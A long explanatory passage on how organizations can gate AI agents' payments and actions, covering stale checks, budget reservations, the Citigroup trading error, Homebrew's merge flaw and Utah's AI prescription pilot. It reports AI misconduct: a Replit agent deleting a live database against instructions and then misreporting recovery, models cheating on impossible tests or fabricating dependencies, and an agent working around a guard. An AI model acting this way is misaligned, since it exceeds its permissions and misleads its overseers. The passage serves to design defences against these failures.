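A gate's verdict covers one proposed payment at one moment. The organization can lose money despite a correct verdict if the facts change before the payment goes out, a different payment goes out, the agent can pay some other way, or several individually acceptable payments add up to too much. These problems can arise whether the gate uses a fixed rule, a proof or a certificate.

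### When the facts change after the check

Suppose the gate approves the 3,200 payment to the packaging firm at noon because the delivery matches the invoice, and the organization sends its payments to the bank at 6 pm. At 3 pm, warehouse staff find that the crates are the wrong size and return them. The payment still goes out at 6 pm, so the organization pays for goods it has sent back.

Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and found that 56 were vulnerable to it, because the agent reads something in one step and relies on it in a later one. Rewriting the user's request to discourage this only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining the two steps in a single tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.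 Even a very short gap can matter, because a web page can change after an agent has chosen where to click but before it clicks, so that the same click does something else. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies this case. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, one of which showed that it affected ten open-source browser agents.

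The remedy is to check the conditions again as part of releasing the money. At 6 pm the gate could compare the order, delivery and account records with the versions it read at noon, and hold any payment whose records have changed. It also has to lock those records until the bank accepts the payment, or they could still change in the shorter time after the second check.

### When a different action runs

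A payment can also change after the gate checks it but before it reaches the bank. Suppose the gate checks the account number at noon, but the payment program looks the number up again at 6 pm. If someone changes the number in the register at 3 pm, the money goes to an account that the gate never checked.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, ties each approval to a digest, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the exact action. In the slides' example, the approval also expires after 15 minutes and can be used only once. For a payment, the digest should cover the supplier, invoice, account, amount and currency. The payment program recalculates the digest from the instruction it is about to send, and stops if the two digests differ.

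Sometimes a gate changes the action it is checking. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) combines three gates for an agent that orders stock. They check whether the agent has authority to place the order, whether the organization can afford it, and whether the data behind it are valid. The data gate can replace a faulty price with a trusted one and let the order continue. In one simulated order, the faulty price gave a value of 31.06, below the authority gate's cap of 35.54, but the corrected price raised the value to 40.02. If each gate checks only the original order, the authority gate passes an order that exceeds its cap after the correction.

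Besanson addresses this by recalculating everything that depends on the corrected value and then running every gate again on the final order. In one run of 10,164 orders, judging each order only once let through 239 that broke the cap. With the second round of checks, none of 30 runs produced a violation. Besanson deliberately set the caps between the faulty and corrected values, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

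The sequence of corrections matters too. Suppose the agent proposes to buy 100 crates at a recorded price of 8, but the true price is 10 and 800 is left in the budget. If the data gate corrects the price first, the cost becomes 1,000 and the budget gate cuts the order to 80 crates. If the budget gate runs first, the cost is still 800, so it changes nothing, and the price correction then pushes the order over budget. Besanson found that the sequence changed the result in 86 of 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets.

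Besanson argues that the action that finally runs satisfies every gate, provided that:

- each gate always gives the same verdict on the same information;
- each correction happens at most once, repeating it would change nothing, and the corrected data pass the data gate;
- the system recalculates every dependent value and reruns every gate;
- no relevant record changes between the last check and the action.

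The last assumption excludes both the returned crates and two agents spending from one budget at the same time. Each gate must also have a veto. If an organization averages three equally weighted verdicts and requires 60%, an action with two passes and one refusal is still approved. Combining gates doesn't detect faults that all of them miss.

A gate can also introduce errors through the data it stores. Besanson's data gate takes its trusted prices from orders it has already admitted, so if it admits a plausible but wrong price, it can later use that price to "correct" other orders. In the daily ordering simulation, this happened 14.7 times per run on average. Requiring three consistent observations before trusting a price reduced that to 0.2. The supplier license avoids most of these complications if its gate admits or stops payments but never edits them.

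### Showing that the checked action is the one that ran

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes records that let an auditor compare what a gate allowed with what happened. The gate signs each verdict, a separate program carries out the action, and a recorder signs each event and links it to the previous one by a digest. A validator accepts the record only if every action that changed something refers to an earlier signed permission covering it, and no refused action had an effect.

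They prove that if an unauthorized action occurs and the record still passes, then someone has forged a signature, two different documents have produced the same digest, or the system has broken one of its operating assumptions. With sound cryptography, the probability of such a record is at most

$$\text{a negligible amount} + \varepsilon_{\text{missing}} + \varepsilon_{\text{undeclared}} + \varepsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

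The three terms are the chances that an action is missing from the record, that an action used an input nobody declared, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gate or the recorder, and that a single gate gives the authoritative verdict. In 10,000 trials of each kind, the validator rejected every altered record and every attempt to bypass the gate. Rhodes and Kang point out that this confirms only that the mechanism works, because the attacks were designed to break its conditions. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds to each execution.

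The narrower the gate's permission, the more closely the record ties the verdict to the payment. The validator checks that the action falls within the authorized scope. If that scope is "pay invoices", a transfer of 4,900 falls within it even though the gate checked one of 3,200, so the permission has to name the account, amount and invoice. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a valid record doesn't show that the rule was good.

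### When another route reaches the same effect

If the agent can pay without going through the gate, the payment may leave no record. Rhodes and Kang show that the record is complete if the program that carries out actions is the only one with the necessary credentials and must get the recorder's signed acknowledgement before it acts. Proof-Carrying Contracts similarly requires the agent to be isolated from the bank.

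The UT Austin slides describe a July 2025 incident in which this separation was missing. An agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but its credentials still worked on the live system. The agent then said, wrongly, that recovery was impossible.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that gates should control effects instead of tools. Permission to use an email tool doesn't limit what gets sent or to whom, and a tool's supplier can change what it does without changing its name. They propose a signed list of possible effects for each version of a tool. If every list is complete and every effect must pass a check, no effect can occur that the organization hasn't authorized. They concede that complete lists are hard to get for outside services, and they haven't measured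 a working system.

For payments, the organization can start by listing every way money leaves, including refunds, company cards, direct debits, payroll and the form for urgent transfers. The gate has to cover every one that the agent can use. The organization can also ask its bank to reject any instruction that the gate's payment program hasn't signed.

### When acceptable payments add up to too much

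Suppose a department has a budget of 100,000 and has spent 92,000. The agent proposes two payments of 4,500 at almost the same time. The gate checks each against the 92,000 already spent, and each passes because it would bring the total to only 96,500. Together they bring the total to 101,000, which is 1,000 over budget.

The gate can prevent this by reserving the money when it checks the payment. Let *B* be the budget, *S* the amount spent, *R* the amount reserved and *v* the new payment. The gate admits the payment only if

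$$S + R + v \le B$$

and in the same step adds *v* to *R*.

| Payment | Spent | Already reserved | Total with this payment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,500 | 92,000 | 0 | 96,500 | Admit and reserve 4,500 |
| Second 4,500 | 92,000 | 4,500 | 101,000 | Stop |

Checking and reserving have to be one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the gate could both read a reserved amount of zero before either records its reservation. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. It also tests several agents drawing on one budget for calls to language models. The agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock, but never with a lock and reservations.

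When the bank confirms a payment, the gate moves the amount from reserved to spent. If the bank refuses it, the gate releases the reservation. If the bank doesn't answer, the money must stay reserved, as Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. If the gate released the first 4,500 without an answer, it could admit the second payment, and the bank might then complete both. Any retry must also carry the original payment's reference so that the bank can recognize a duplicate. The drawback is that money can stay reserved until someone finds out what happened to the payment.

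### Limits over time and across agents

A supplier could get around the 5,000 cap by splitting a purchase of 12,000 into three orders of 4,000, each invoiced separately. The daily per-recipient limit described earlier would stop this if it covered a longer period, such as 30 days, and counted reserved payments as well as completed ones.

A rolling period is safer than a calendar month, because a monthly limit of 10,000 would let the supplier receive 10,000 on 31 May and another 10,000 on 1 June. Wei and Xiong warn of the same problem when each task gets a fresh budget, since someone can split one goal into many tasks. They recommend also limiting the total across all tasks done on one person's behalf.

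Limiting each agent doesn't hold the organization to the same limit either. If two agents can each pay a supplier 10,000 a month, the supplier can receive 20,000. Both agents should therefore reserve money in the same ledger. Zhu and Wang prove that if a network fault cuts the agents off from the ledger, they can safely continue only by spending shares set aside for them in advance. In the budget example, if each agent held half of the remaining 8,000, neither could make a payment of 4,500, although the department could afford it. For most invoices it would be better to wait for the network.

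Limiting a total won't catch some harmful combinations of actions. One agent might create an order, another record a delivery and a third pay the invoice, so that the organization pays for goods that never existed. The gate can require that the order and the delivery record come from different people, neither of whom controls the payment agent. But such a rule works only for combinations that its writers anticipated.

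### Citigroup's blocks and warnings

A human trader's mistaken share sale at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 shows what can happen when some failed checks stop an action and others only produce a warning. In May 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm about £62 million in total for failures in its controls.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created 349 orders worth $444 billion. The system had hard and soft limits, and a trader could override only the soft ones.

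| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader dismissed the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

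The trader saw one box with 711 messages, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 concerned hard limits and the rest soft ones. One click overrode all the soft limits. A final box then showed the total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's controls had several of the failures already described. The hard limit of $2 billion applied to each order, so 291 smaller orders totalling $196 billion could pass. The New York desk had a hard limit on the total, but the London desk didn't. London had a hard limit on the size of an order relative to normal trading in a share, but only for orders sent to the market by a different route. The FCA found that either of the last two limits, had it applied, would have stopped all of these orders.

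The system also couldn't get a price for the index, so it couldn't check the total against London's soft limit of $100 million. It displayed the warning "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." Another field substituted −1 for the missing price and displayed −58,000,000, which the trader took as confirmation of the intended amount. A gate that fails closed would have stopped the whole sale when it couldn't calculate the total.

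### Who should be able to override a gate

A check is only a warning if the person it is meant to stop can dismiss the result. Warnings can be useful, but an organization shouldn't count on them to prevent harm.

Approving a payment that failed a condition of the license is part of ordinary review, as when a reviewer approves the glassware supplier's payment after a phone call. But some limits, such as the department's budget and the list of banned payees, should apply to reviewed payments too. An override is permission to break one of these limits.

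An override should exist only if waiting could do more harm than a wrong payment and someone can establish facts that the gate can't. A hospital that has used up its budget may still need to pay for medicine today. A payment that the law forbids should have no override, and a broken register doesn't justify one if the payment can wait until morning.

Neither the agent nor the person who requested the payment should ever be able to override the check. The department's manager has an interest in approving the second payment of 4,500, so someone responsible for the whole organization's finances should decide. Larger amounts could require two people. The UT Austin slides recommend stronger proof of identity, a log and a later review for emergency overrides, and warn against treating an unavailable approver as having agreed. Each override should cover one exact payment and one named limit, so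 that nobody can dismiss 700 objections at once. The gate should still enter the payment in the ledger, which would then correctly show 101,000.

The organization also has to control who can change the limits. If the person running the payment agent can raise the cap to 50,000 for an afternoon, that person can in effect override it, even if the organization never meant to allow that. The PRA reports that traders using another Citigroup system changed a limit on trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Internal reviews in 2020 had also found that managers in part of the share-trading business weren't monitoring how often traders overrode soft limits.

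## Testing the gate against an adversary

A fraudster may get a payment past a human reviewer with an urgent email or a familiar name. Neither has any effect on a gate that only compares records, so the fraudster needs a payment that passes the check.

The gate makes some frauds harder and others easier to repeat. A clerk who approves one false invoice may grow suspicious of a similar one later, but a gate that admits one payment will admit every other payment with the same features. Twenty payments just under the cap would cost the organization almost 100,000 without anyone reading them. The adversary may also be the agent, if its training has rewarded it for getting tasks past a check.

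An attacker can target the wording of the rule, the facts the gate reads, the program that reads and checks them, or the authority to change the rule or the program. An attacker can also exploit the limits by shaping a case to fall just inside them.

### The wording of the rule

If an adversary attacks the wording, the precondition still holds. Image recognition researchers met this problem years ago with classifiers that attach a certificate to a label. The certificate guaranteed that no change to the image below a certain size would change the label, and was meant to protect against images that someone had altered slightly to fool the classifier.

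In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images by more than the certified size while keeping them natural-looking. The classifiers mislabelled these images and still issued certificates. On a standard set of small photographs, the certificates for the altered images were on average stronger than those for the originals at all four settings tested. On a set of larger photographs, they were stronger on average at one of three settings. Every certificate was, in the paper's words, "still technically correct", because a small further change would not have altered the wrong label. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a certificate as evidence that the label is right.

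Later work found that certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses the certificates to find smaller alterations. It found the smallest alteration 74% more often than comparable attacks did. A payment gate could similarly leak information if it told a supplier how many more days a new account had to wait. The organization can give its reviewers the full reason and tell the supplier only that the payment is under review.

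When the fault is in the wording of the conditions, the gate's log looks normal. A harmful payment reveals the fault if it still passes when someone checks every condition against the original documents, as with the payments to a known payee that *NOMOS* let through. The organization will usually learn of such a payment from a complaint, a bank statement or its random sample.

One defense is to look for protections that the rule doesn't require. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, each with a computer-checked proof. They changed seven lines in one system to switch off the code that ignores repeated requests, and it still passed verification because the specification had never required it to carry out each request only once. The developers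 confirmed the omission but didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently.

An organization can try the same thing on a copy of its payment gate. If it removes the check for earlier payments and every test still passes, the tests would not detect the loss of that check.

### The facts that the gate reads

An attacker who can't satisfy the rule can try to supply false facts, such as a backdated account or a forged delivery record. Research on coding agents shows that a model may do something similar without outside help.

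*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to set up software with a missing component. Some created a substitute so that the tests would pass. This happened less often when they were told not to do it, but it still happened. A payment agent that can write to the warehouse system might likewise create a delivery record when one is missing. It could do this without intending to steal, since the payment requires a record and creating one finishes the task.

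Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this tendency in *ImpossibleBench* by giving models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed the tests had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks based on real software projects. Newer models cheat less but haven't stopped. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when told not to.

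Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests cut it to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored honest performance and stopped them from rewriting the tests, though other kinds of cheating remained. Letting the model stop and flag the task for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

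That result is relevant to whether the gate should refuse failing payments outright or let the agent send them to a reviewer. Review gives the agent an honest way to finish its work. Without that option, the agent may have more reason to look for a way to make the payments pass.

A condition that legitimate cases can't meet creates the same pressure. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for such conditions in programming tasks before an agent starts work. It translates the task description and the tests into formal statements, then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. The proof covers only the translations, so someone still has to confirm that they match the original description and tests.

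Passing the visible tests can also be weak evidence when the task is possible. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used the same features together. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests, but many failed hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just memorized the test inputs.

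An honest agent may also fail to make features work together, so the gap doesn't measure cheating alone. The cause matters little to an organization that approves code changes, since either way a program passed its tests without doing its job. The organization can keep some tests hidden from the agent and run them before the merge.

For payments, one warning sign is that the gate stops a payment for missing evidence and the evidence appears just afterward, especially if the agent's account created it. Another is a series of payments whose orders and delivery records all come from one person. The organization should have different people record the order and the delivery, and should let the agent read these records but never write them.

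### The program that reads and checks

Homebrew is a free program for installing software, used mainly on Macs. Its volunteer maintainers keep a short file, called a cask, for each of thousands of applications. The cask specifies which version to install and where to download it. In 2021 the project allowed one kind of change to these files to be merged automatically. If a proposal changed only a cask's version number, one program approved it, and its approval triggered another program to merge it.

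On 18 April 2021 a security researcher reported a flaw in this arrangement. According to Homebrew's disclosure, the approving program used an outside component to read the list of changed lines, and someone could write a proposal so that the component missed some of them. The program could therefore approve a proposal containing other code as if it changed only the version number. With the project's permission, the researcher demonstrated the flaw by making a harmless change to one cask.

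The maintainers reversed the change and removed both programs. They also took away their bots' ability to change cask files and required a maintainer to review every proposal. Users didn't have to do anything.

The maintainers had treated a component's interpretation of the change as the change itself. The precondition was false, but the gate evaluated it as true because it checked different content from what was merged. A safer gate would itself insert the new version number into the existing file and admit the proposal only if the whole proposed file was identical to the result. Any content the gate's designers hadn't thought of would then cause a mismatch and stop the merge. A payment gate can do the same by building the bank instruction from its own records and comparing it with the one the agent proposed.

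Even a perfect reading of the change would have left another risk, because a new version number points users to a new download. According to Homebrew's current documentation, a cask's checksum, a code that identifies the exact contents of a download, doesn't prove that the program is trustworthy.

According to the same documentation, a person reviews and merges every change, with a narrow exception for Homebrew's own code. An automated process can approve a lead maintainer's proposal if it has waited at least 48 hours without human review, passes the automated tests and an AI review, and leaves sensitive files alone. Homebrew therefore uses a license again, but only for a few trusted authors, and a person must still issue a release before the change reaches most users.

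The verified systems had a similar weakness where checked and unchecked code met. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the three systems and found 16, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. In four comparable systems without proofs, developers confirmed 12 protocol bugs in one year. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, though three research prototypes are a small sample.

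One of the tool bugs is especially relevant to a gate. The program that ran the verification stopped reading the results after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed and reported success for any program it checked. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly testing the tools with cases that should fail. An organization could send several known-bad payments through the live gate each morning, block them from reaching the bank, and suspend the license if the gate passed any of them.

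Two programs that look correct can also read the same text differently. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write programs that check the answers of automated reasoning tools. People review the specifications but not the code. In one part of the system, two programs divided the same text into symbols differently, so the system certified a false claim. The agents' own tests had all passed. An independent review found the problem, and the two programs now follow the same rules for reading text.

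The gate might read "1.500" as one and a half while the payment program reads it as fifteen hundred. A difference between the amount in the gate's log and the amount the bank confirms would suggest this. The best defense is to convert the text once, reject anything that isn't in the expected format, and give both programs the converted value.

A proof can be valid but prove the wrong thing. Philipp found a reasoning tool that ignored instructions to withdraw some of its assumptions, so it solved a different problem from the one in the input. Its proof was correct for that problem, and a verified checker accepted it. *TLA-Verus* (2026) accepts an agent's proof only if the agent has left the original task unchanged and hasn't used commands that declare a claim true without proving it.

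### The authority to change the rule or the checker

If a checker is hard to fool, it may be easier to change the rule, skip the check or alter the way the result is reported. Philipp tested these routes by planting defects in the system and counting how many its automatic defenses missed:

| Planted defect | Number tried | Number missed |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty translation of a program into the formula to be proved | 39 | 0 |
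| Change to an approved specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that reports the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checker rejected every false certificate. The failures were in the ordinary tools around it, which AI agents had also written. One tool stopped agents from editing an approved specification in the usual way, but not by other means. Nothing tested whether the tests could fail. In another case, the checker rejected a proof, but altered reporting code displayed it as verified. Philipp also found that one important check ran only because the agents had been told to run it.

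Fixes to the tools stopped all the planted defects, but Philipp cautions that this doesn't show they would stop new variants. The first fix to the reporting code had failed against two variants. The test also covered only attacks that someone had thought of in advance.

Agents can get around a guard without meaning any harm. In Philipp's system, an agent was cleaning up after the tests when a guard blocked it from deleting some leftover work. The agent then tried a command the guard didn't cover, but a separate permission check stopped it. The episode supports Wei and Xiong's argument for controlling effects. Philipp's guards also ran under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could in principle have disabled them.

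An organization should keep the payment gate's rule, program and tests under an account that neither the agent nor the person running it can use. A second machine can regularly compare the digest of the running program with that of the approved version. Signs of trouble include a mismatch, a rule version with no record of approval, or a sudden drop in stopped payments.

An attacker could tamper with the gate without breaking the rule. The gate could refuse every payment to one supplier, or send copies of bank details to an outsider, and still never release a payment that failed a condition. Philipp notes the same gap in a specification that states only what acceptance must guarantee. The organization can close part of this gap by testing the gate with payments that should pass and by blocking any network connection the gate doesn't need.

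### Cases shaped to fall just inside the limit

People often adjust a case to stay under a limit, and economists have measured how often this happens in government purchasing. In Colombia, public bodies can use a fast procedure for purchases under a limit that depends on each body's budget and rises every January with the minimum wage.

*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) uses the pattern of purchases further from the limit to estimate how many would fall just below it if buyers ignored it. Between 2015 and 2026, there were 49,631 more purchases than expected in the range from 95% to 100% of the limit. This excess made up 86% of all purchases in that range. The cluster moved with the limit each year and didn't appear at the previous year's limit, which a preference for round numbers can't explain.

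They found a smaller cluster of purchases just below a second, higher limit, above which buyers normally have to hold an open tender. These purchases attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for those just above the limit. Colombian law lets buyers add up to half of a contract's original value after it is awarded, and 46.2% of the purchases in the cluster later grew past the limit they had avoided.

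These figures don't show how much of the bunching was corrupt. A buyer may trim a budget to avoid weeks of paperwork, and purchases that buyers choose to keep small may differ from others in ways that affect the number of bidders. Splitting large purchases into smaller ones explained little of the bunching. But the limit clearly influenced purchase amounts. In Chile, where purchases also bunched below the limits, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching at one limit after the government abolished it in 2024.

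An organization can look for the same pattern below its cap of 5,000. Suppose 60 payments in a month fall between 4,500 and 4,750, and 230 between 4,750 and 5,000. If larger payments are normally rarer, the higher range should hold fewer than 60, so at least 170 payments need an explanation. They might be for a popular machine that costs 4,900. To find out, the organization could lower the cap to 4,000 in a few departments. Payments for the machine would stay at 4,900, while payments sized to fit under the cap would move below 4,000.

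The 30-day condition needs a similar check. A large number of first payments to new accounts on day 30 or 31 would suggest that someone was waiting to meet the condition.

The organization can limit the total paid to each supplier and apply the cap to the final value of an order, including later additions. It can also have reviewers check a random share of the payments nearest the cap. Lowering the cap for everyone would only move the cluster of payments to the new cap.

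### Publishing or hiding the rule

The argument for secrecy is that attackers who can read a rule know exactly what they have to satisfy. The evidence gives this some support. Colombia's limits are public, and buyers followed them closely as the limits changed each year. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. German tax law keeps details of its filter secret for the same reason.

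The case against keeping the rule secret is that people can't find mistakes in a rule they can't read. An outside researcher found Homebrew's flaw, and independent review found an error in Philipp's system that the agents' own tests had missed. A secret rule might contain similar errors for years, and an attacker who discovered one would have no reason to report it.

This supports outside review more than full publication, since an organization can show its rule to auditors in confidence. But secrecy gives a payment gate limited protection. Employees and suppliers, who are well placed to commit this kind of fraud, can learn much of the rule by noticing which payments stall. Hiding the rule also makes honest work harder, because suppliers may leave out an order number if they don't know an invoice needs one.

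The organization can instead reveal the conditions and hide the parts it can easily change. Suppliers need to know what they must provide, and outside reviewers should see the whole rule. The organization can keep secret which payments it will sample, which patterns currently lead to extra review, and some of the cases it uses to test the gate. If any of these leak, the organization can replace them without rewriting the license. The facts of a case can stay private too, as in Gabbay's certificate scheme.

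The organization can decide whether a condition should let payments skip review by asking whether it would still prevent fraud if the fraudster had read it. Requiring different people to record the order and the delivery would still prevent fraud unless those people worked together. A fraudster who knew about a search for phrases common in false invoices could reword the invoice, so that search is better used to send licensed payments to a reviewer than as a condition for skipping review.

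Applicants for loans or benefits have a stronger claim to see the rule than suppliers do, since they may need it to contest a refusal. If a condition in such a license works only while it stays secret, the organization should replace it with one it could explain to the person affected.

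## Starting, auditing and withdrawing a license

Tests before launch cover only the payments that someone thought to include. An organization has to run a license to learn how it handles the payments that arrive, and can limit any damage by expanding the gate's authority in stages.

In the first stage, people decide every payment as before, and the gate only records what it would have done. Reviewers shouldn't see its verdict, since wrong AI advice misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. If the gate would have admitted a payment that a reviewer stopped, someone else should check it against the original documents, because it may be a false license. If the gate would have stopped a payment that a reviewer approved, either the reviewer missed something or the rule is too narrow.

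This stage can reveal more false licenses than the later ones, because people read every payment before it goes out. If ten of the month's 8,000 licensed payments are bad, reviewers with a 70% catch rate will stop about seven, but reviewers with a 13.6% catch rate will stop only one or two, and the organization may conclude that its rule is nearly perfect. A department without time to read everything carefully could run this stage on a few suppliers first.

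In the second stage, the gate releases payments and people read every one soon afterward. This works well for decisions the organization can reverse, but it can't reverse most bank transfers, so later review mainly stops a mistake from happening again. The organization could therefore start with a cap of 500 and raise it to 5,000 as results come in. In the third stage, people read only a random sample of the licensed payments.

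Before the first stage begins, the organization should write down which results allow it to advance and which require it to go back. Otherwise, people who are used to a lighter workload will decide whether the results are good enough.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is piloting a similar sequence for medical decisions. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the pilot as the first state-approved program of its kind in the United States. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025.

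Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

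The agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every AI renewal decision afterward.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

The state later made the first phase longer. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group must now reach 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to the second phase.

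A patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the photo and checks that the name matches the patient's. Doctronic then looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. If everything matches, the AI asks the patient about their health and decides whether to renew.

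Only some of these steps could belong to a precondition:

| Question | Source of the answer | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drug on the list? | The agreement | Yes |
| Does a prescription exist at this dose? | Dispensing record, photo of the label | Yes, from the record, but a model reads the photo |
| Is this the right patient? | Outside identity service | Yes |
| Has the patient reached the limit on renewals without a visit? | Renewal and visit records | Yes, if the records are complete |
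| Does another drug interact with this one? | Dispensing record, patient's answers | Partly, since the patient may forget a supplement |
| Does the drug still work, without serious side effects? | Patient's answers | No, the AI judges |
| Has the patient's condition changed? | Patient's answers | No, the AI judges |

A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail could satisfy the first four conditions and still be harmed by the drug. The checks limit which prescriptions the AI may renew, and the AI then decides which of those to renew. By the third phase, Utah would combine a checked boundary with an AI reviewer, much as Codex does with its sandbox.

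The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that a dispensing record omits laboratory results, blood pressure and new diagnoses. A doctor may have stopped the drug at a recent visit while the prescription still looks active. The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record, but recommended only encouraging patients to grant it and recording why any decline. It reasoned that many ordinary renewals are made with equally little information, and that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

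For some riskier drugs, the memorandum proposes conditions that a program could check. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, would need current laboratory results on file before each release, a physician visit at about day 90, and a review twice a year. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These conditions would replace part of a patient's account with a dated record, though the AI's judgment would still be needed.

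### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

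The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician without recommending renewal. Physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals and found the other 31% too cautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewal for about 720. The first physician would question about 65 of these recommendations, and neither physician would support about 22.

The 91% is a better guide than the 97% to agreement with a single reviewer. A second physician looked only at cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also read some of the approved cases, they might have questioned a few. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites the 97% and calls the results very reasonable.

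Agreement also doesn't establish that a renewal was safe. The physicians relied on information that the AI had gathered, so both could be wrong if the AI failed to ask a relevant question. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians wanted confirmatory laboratory results, among other things, before approving the other 9%. Requiring a recent test for renewal might therefore remove some of that disagreement.

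The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging for ordinary cases but weak evidence about rare, dangerous ones. Ordinary differences of opinion already keep the agreement rate below 100%, so a few harmful renewals would hardly change it.

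### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected on clinical grounds that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine the data. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't settle the board's objection to later phases, when some patients would get renewals that no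 physician had read. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The state has since set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list, butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the January announcement, so the results published so far come from a system in which a physician checks every prescription renewal. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ, the agreement does not renew automatically, and the state decides whether to continue it.

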